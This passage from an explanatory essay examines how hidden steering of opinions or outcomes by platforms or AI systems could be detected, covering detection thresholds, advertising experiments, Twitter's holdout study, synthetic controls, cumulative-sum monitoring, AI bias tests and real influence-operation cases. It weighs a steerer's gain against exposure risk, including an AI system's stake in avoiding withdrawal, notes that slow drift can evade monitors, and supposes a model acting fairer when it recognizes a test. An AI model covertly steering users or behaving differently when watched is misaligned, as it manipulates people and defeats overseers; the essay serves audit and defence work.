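Any test on that reading could raise alarms at most 1.8 percentage points more often with the push than without it, even if the observer knew exactly where the system would have been without the push. If all seven pushes between two readings simply added up in the same direction, the limit would still be about 12 points.

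The effect of the control is far easier to see. The uncontrolled system takes an average of 75.1 steps to complete a loop and 2.3 loops to change wings. In a run of 8,000 steps, we would therefore expect

8,000 / (2.3 × 75.1) ≈ 46 switches

In a successfully controlled run, the system never switches wings. The centres of the wings lie at X = 8.5 and X = −8.5, each six times the reading error from the midpoint, so the readings show which wing the system is in despite the noise.

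As an approximation, suppose the system had about a 43 percent chance of switching in every loop, although the real chance depends on its state. The probability of no switch would then be less than 1 percent over nine loops and less than one in 10²⁶ over a whole run. Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2024), in *Leading the Lorenz 63 system toward the prescribed regime*, tried another control method in 1,000 shorter runs of 2,000 steps. Without control, we would expect about 12 switches in each of these runs, so an observer would notice successful control there too.

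A controller that prevented only one switch in ten would be harder to notice. A test with 80 percent power would need about 76,000 steps to detect it, nearly ten times the length of Miyoshi and Sun's runs. But the system would still change wings about 42 times in every 8,000 steps, so the controller would be of little use to anyone who wanted to keep the system in one wing.

### How the steerer learns what works

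As in the hypothetical storm trial, natural variation also makes it hard for the steerer to learn whether its pushes work. Advertisers have this problem even though they don't need to hide. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial companies spent a total of $2.8 million on advertisements.

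A typical campaign cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 percent return, it had to raise each person's purchases by an average of 35 cents over two weeks. Purchases averaged $7 per person but had a standard deviation of $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. By the standard used above, an advertiser would need about 720,000 people per group to detect the 35-cent increase. Lewis and Rao calculate that an advertiser with 100,000 people per group would miss it 74 percent of the time.

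Detecting that advertising has some effect is easier than measuring its return. Only three of the 25 advertising experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10 percent return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. The 2015 version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, concludes that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, each being one person observed for one week.

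Better analysis helps only a little. Accounting for people's earlier purchases removed up to 40 percent of the variation in sales, and even removing half of the variation would improve precision only as much as doubling the number of people. Measuring sales for longer can make the effect harder to detect if the effect fades. Lewis and Rao show that another week of data is useful only if the effect in that week is at least half the average effect in the weeks before.

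Advertisers can't safely avoid these problems by comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who didn't. Suppose an advertisement pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't see it, that difference would be 600 times the effect being measured. Economists at eBay ran a very large experiment on the company's search advertising and estimated a return of −68 percent. The company's earlier, non-randomized methods seem to have greatly overstated the benefit. A steerer that judged its pushes without randomizing them could believe for years that it had influence when it had little or none.

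These results concern purchases at large companies, and small firms or new products may be easier to study. Yes-or-no choices also vary much less than spending, but political advertisers still have similar difficulties. Figures cited by Lewis and Rao imply that a campaign would need a study of about 400,000 people to show that an ineffective advertisement was not winning votes at $50 each.

An AI assistant with hundreds of millions of users could reach such numbers quickly. The platform would also have a record of which users received which answers, which an outside observer might have to find out. The need to learn what works is therefore a smaller obstacle to a persistent bias for a large platform than for an ordinary advertiser. It remains a serious obstacle to single timed pushes, because having many users doesn't provide many comparable turning points. If the steerer compares randomly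 chosen groups to learn what works, an investigator who obtains its records can use the same comparison to measure its influence.

### Comparing the gain with the cost of exposure

Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how much it raises the odds of the outcome, and on the chance and cost of exposure:

expected gain = (rise in probability × value of outcome) − (chance of exposure × cost of exposure)

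In the earlier election with 10,000 voters and a known baseline, suppose candidate A's victory is worth $10 million to the steerer, exposure would cost the steerer $10 million, and every alarm leads to an investigation that finds any steering.

An actor content with slightly better odds might choose the 0.2-point tilt. This raises A's chance of winning by about 16 percentage points, worth $1.6 million, and carries a 7 percent chance of exposure, which costs $0.7 million on average, so the expected gain is about $0.9 million. An actor that needs near certainty has to choose the 1.5-point tilt. This raises A's chance by 50 points, worth $5 million, but the 85 percent chance of exposure costs $8.5 million on average, so the expected loss is $3.5 million.

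The modest actor breaks even when its loss from exposure is about 2.3 times the value of the outcome, and the actor that needs near certainty breaks even at about 0.6 times. A severe enough penalty therefore deters both. An AI system that operators would withdraw after exposure could lose every later opportunity to influence events, which may be worth far more to it than one election.

The result also depends on how often investigators find the cause after an alarm. If they find it only one time in five, the expected cost of exposure for the actor that needs near certainty falls to $1.7 million, and its loss becomes a gain of $3.3 million. It would then do better than the modest actor, even though the test still raises an alarm 85 percent of the time.

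## How hidden steering is looked for in practice

Whether the threat of exposure deters a steerer depends on how often investigators find the cause of an alarm, which depends on the records and comparisons they have. The most reliable comparison is with a randomized holdout, and Twitter kept a very large one for years.

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter began ranking posts by algorithm in 2016, it left a randomly chosen 1 percent of accounts on the old chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this control group with a random 4 percent of accounts that had the ranked feed. By 2020 the control group included nearly 2 million accounts in daily use.

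They defined the reach of a set of posts as the number of users who saw at least one of them, and then calculated

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

An amplification of zero means both groups were equally likely to see the posts. The researchers applied this measure to posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167 percent and the Liberals by 43 percent. In Germany the difference could have been due to chance.

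When the researchers looked at politicians one at a time, however, they found no detectable link between party and amplification. Both results can be right, because the audiences of politicians in the same party may overlap. Suppose two politicians each reach 100 people in the control group, with no overlap, and 200 people in a ranked-feed group of the same size, so each has an amplification of 100 percent. If their ranked-feed audiences don't overlap either, the party's total reach doubles from 200 to 400. If those audiences are identical, the party still reaches only 200 people and its amplification is zero. An auditor should decide what would count as bias before looking at the data, because otherwise a platform can later defend itself with whichever measure suits it.

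As in the X experiment, the tilt could have arisen without anyone choosing it, because Twitter trained its ranking models to predict which posts a user would like, repost or reply to. Huszár and colleagues measured only what people saw, which may have had little effect on how they voted.

### Contamination and who runs the experiment

A holdout group shows the full effect of a treatment only if the treatment doesn't reach the people in the holdout group. On Twitter it did reach them, because users with a chronological feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and reposted. Huszár and colleagues expect that this contamination made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the algorithm's effect.

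Contamination can hide most of an effect. Suppose a ranked feed raises support for a policy by 4 percentage points among its users, and their posts and conversations raise it by 3 points in the holdout. The comparison shows an effect of 1 point, although support in the whole population has risen by almost 4. Contamination is especially likely in a holdout of 1 percent, because nearly everyone its members talk to is in the treated population. An experimenter can reduce the problem by assigning whole cities instead of individuals, but then has perhaps 50 cities to compare instead of millions of people.

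A holdout also measures only the effects of what the platform withheld. Twitter's control group still received personalized notifications, search results and suggestions of accounts to follow, and the same rules for removing posts applied to everyone. A bias in any of these could have affected both groups equally.

Twitter assigned the accounts, delivered the feeds and recorded what people saw, and several of the researchers worked for the company. The company let them publish a result that invited criticism, which counts in its favour. But a platform that wanted to hide its steering could apply the same bias to the control group or alter the records. For outsiders to trust the result, somebody independent has to choose the groups at random and check what each one receives. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned the groups themselves when they paid X users to switch feeds, but they could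 only choose between the two feeds that X offered.

A ranked feed can be compared with a chronological one, which is fairly neutral, but an AI assistant has no neutral way to answer a question. An auditor could give the control group an older version or a competitor's product. The experiment would then measure only the difference between the two assistants, so it would not detect any bias they shared.

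### When there is no control group

If nobody kept a holdout group, an auditor has to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. An interrupted time series analysis extends the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened afterward.

Suppose a company updates its AI assistant in one country at the end of December, and an auditor suspects that the new version favours fixed-rate mortgages. The share of new mortgages with fixed rates had been rising by 0.2 percentage points a month and reached 60 percent in December. If the trend had continued, the share would have been 61.2 percent in June, but it was 63.2 percent, so the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. But if interest rates also changed that spring, borrowers might have switched without encouragement from the assistant.

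A synthetic control can allow for such events. The auditor looks for a weighted mix of places without the update whose combined figures matched those of the updated place beforehand. The auditor then uses the mix to estimate what would have happened there without the update. Here, a mix of 60 percent country B and 40 percent country C matches the earlier figures.

| Share of fixed-rate mortgages | June before the update | December | June after the update |
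|---|---|---|---|
| Country B | 62.0% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Country C | 54.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Mixture of B and C | 58.8% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Country with the update | 58.8% | 60.0% | 63.2% |

The estimated effect falls to 0.9 points because more than half of the apparent effect also occurred in countries that had no update. A real analysis would match many more dates, since two are easy to match by accident. To judge whether 0.9 points is unusual, the auditor can repeat the calculation for other countries as if each had received the update. If there are 19 such countries and all show smaller gaps, the country with the update had about a one in 20 chance of ranking first by luck.

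Neither method is much help with a unique event such as a particular election, because no mixture of foreign elections reliably predicts its result.

A slow drift that begins at launch is also hard to find. Suppose the assistant's bias had caused 0.05 points of the monthly rise in fixed-rate mortgages since the records began. The auditor's trend line would include that effect, so no gap would appear, even though the bias would have added 3 points after five years. Records from before the launch would help only partly, because even an unbiased assistant may change how people choose mortgages. If the company launched the assistant everywhere at once, there would be no unaffected country to use for a synthetic control.

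### Monitoring for a change

Some auditors may prefer to watch a system continuously. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up small deviations that would look harmless on any one day.

Suppose an auditor collects 2,500 answers from an assistant every day, and half of them normally favour option A. Chance typically moves the daily share by 1 percentage point. The auditor wants to notice a rise to 51 percent, and updates a running total each day:

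new total = old total + today's share − 50.5, or zero if the result is negative

The 50.5 is halfway between the normal share and the one the auditor is looking for. The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5. In this example, the bias begins on day 5.

| Day | Share favouring A | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 49.2% | 0 |
| 3 | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 50.1% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 51.6% | 1.6 |
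| 6 | 50.8% | 1.9 |
| 7 | 52.1% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 50.2% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 51.5% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 51.7% | 5.4 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth day of the bias, sooner than the average of about ten days. If the auditor instead waited for a single day with a share above 53 percent, detection would take about 44 days on average, and false alarms would be slightly more common.

Lowering the alarm level from 5 to 4 cuts the average delay from about ten days to eight, but false alarms then occur about every 11 months instead of every two and a half years. Smaller biases take much longer to find. With the level at 5, a rise of a quarter of a point would go unnoticed for about 140 days on average. An auditor with 1,000 such charts should expect about one false alarm a day.

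These figures assume that the auditor knows the normal share and keeps it fixed. Auditors have good reasons to update it, because users' questions and the news change. But if they recalculate it every month from recent answers, a slow enough drift never sets off the alarm. A bias present on the first day becomes part of the normal share.

### Tests on AI models

AI developers test their own models for political slant, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published such tests in late 2025. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. Another model grades whether the two answers are equally good. This can detect a broad slant, but a good average across many topics could hide a strong bias on one. Such tests also don't cover the kind of technical advice from an AI agent that strongly influenced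 specialists in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment. And a model that recognized the test could answer more fairly than it does with ordinary users.

Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by asking a model the same questions at different times. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley compared GPT-4's answers from March and June and reported that it had become much worse at recognizing prime numbers. Critics pointed out that all the numbers in the original test were prime. The model's answers had really changed, from nearly always saying that a number was prime to nearly always saying that it wasn't, but the model had probably been no better at the task in March.

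Checks like this need many repetitions because a model can answer the same question differently each time. They also miss any bias that appears only in conversations with particular users. An auditor may have to take the company's word on whether it has changed the system. In *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) cites an analysis of an official audit of TikTok in which the auditors could not verify whether the company had modified its systems during the period they were examining.

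### The hidden accounts on Reddit

Known cases show which of these methods investigators relied on. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The AI tailored some arguments to each person's age, gender and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. Some accounts used invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim.

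According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments. The awards were public, but they would have looked suspicious only to someone who knew which accounts to group together.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025 because the researchers wrote to tell them. The moderators' announcement, in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), calls this message a disclosure step in the study's approved plan. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply and told the forum's users on 26 April.

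Reddit's automated spam filters had caught most of the accounts earlier. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users. This fits the moderators' list of 13 accounts that were still active. But there is no sign that anyone at Reddit recognized the accounts as parts of one operation or warned the moderators. A steerer with no duty to disclose could have replaced the blocked accounts and continued.

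### The operations that OpenAI reported

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to two covert influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Both left traces that were mostly not statistical.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors about their work, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught. The reports described a fake research centre in Latin America and a campaign in Peru, where the operators posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news story about one event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest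 banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

This long chain of events began with a small deception, but it isn't good evidence of reliable steering. The operation targeted Latin America, and it is unclear whether anyone had planned the Polish reaction. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused. People who steer on behalf of others have a reason to exaggerate, so even their internal records are not conclusive evidence of what they achieved.

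The research centre's own publications would have been a poor place to look for signs of AI, because its local employees wrote much of the material themselves. The centre presented itself as a group studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and the employees, who apparently didn't know who was behind it, wrote in good faith (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

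The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, beginning in July 2025. One of the journalists claimed to be American. But NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports that Instagram's public information placed his account in Iran, and that X's showed he connected through an app from West Asia. Anyone could have checked this information, but the articles kept appearing for 15 months.

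News coverage of the two cases doesn't explain what first drew OpenAI's attention, so an automated alarm may have played a part. But the accounts were connected to an operation by their text, their locations and the false identities they supported, and nobody found either operation by noticing a change in public opinion.

A record like this overrepresents careless operators because it leaves out undiscovered cases. A group that wrote its reports by hand, or ran an openly available model on its own computers, would not appear in OpenAI's records.

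Investigators can sometimes estimate how many operations they have missed. Suppose a platform finds 30 operations and outside researchers find 20, including 10 that the platform also found. The platform has found half of the researchers' operations. If it has also found half of all operations, there are about 60 in total, and about 20 remain undiscovered. This calculation assumes that every operation is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. If some operations are too well hidden for either search, the true total is higher, but the data can't show by how much.

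### What outsiders can obtain under EU law

Many of these checks need data that only the platform has. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some of it from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask a company directly for data already visible to the public, such as posts and likes. They must apply to a national regulator for internal data, and the regulator can require the company to provide it.

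Internal data is much more useful for finding hidden steering. It includes what individual users were shown and the results of a company's tests of its algorithms, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*, a report on a November 2026 meeting in Paris. With such data, outside researchers could analyse an experiment like Twitter's, although they would still depend on the company to have run it honestly.

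This route opened in October 2025 and has produced very little so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that a speaker at a Hamburg conference in September said regulators had not yet approved any applications.

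DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request almost four months later because the team had failed on five of seven points, including proof of its independence from commercial interests. The conditions protect users' privacy, but a four-month wait could easily outlast an election campaign. Applicants must also specify which data they need, but the catalogues in which companies are supposed to list their internal data are still superficial.

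Access to public data has improved after a long dispute with X. The European Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, write that X had accepted only 4.7 percent of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one organization free access for a study of the Hungarian election. In July the Commission accepted X's promise to give eligible researchers free access and to decide on requests faster. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, notes that researchers will have to submit applications to learn whether X keeps this promise.

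The data can also be incomplete. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the official research tools left out about half of the content users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Gauthier and colleagues' browser extension avoided this problem by recording what appeared on users' screens. Researchers can use such recordings to check whether a platform's data is complete, but only for people who agree to take part.

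The law's stricter rules will soon cover ChatGPT too. On 31 August 2026, the Commission classified it as a very large search engine, because it can search the web to answer a question. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply. People's conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the right to public data will be of little use. Researchers will need access to internal data to look for bias in its answers to real users. They will probably also have to meet strict security conditions, because those conversations can contain very personal information.
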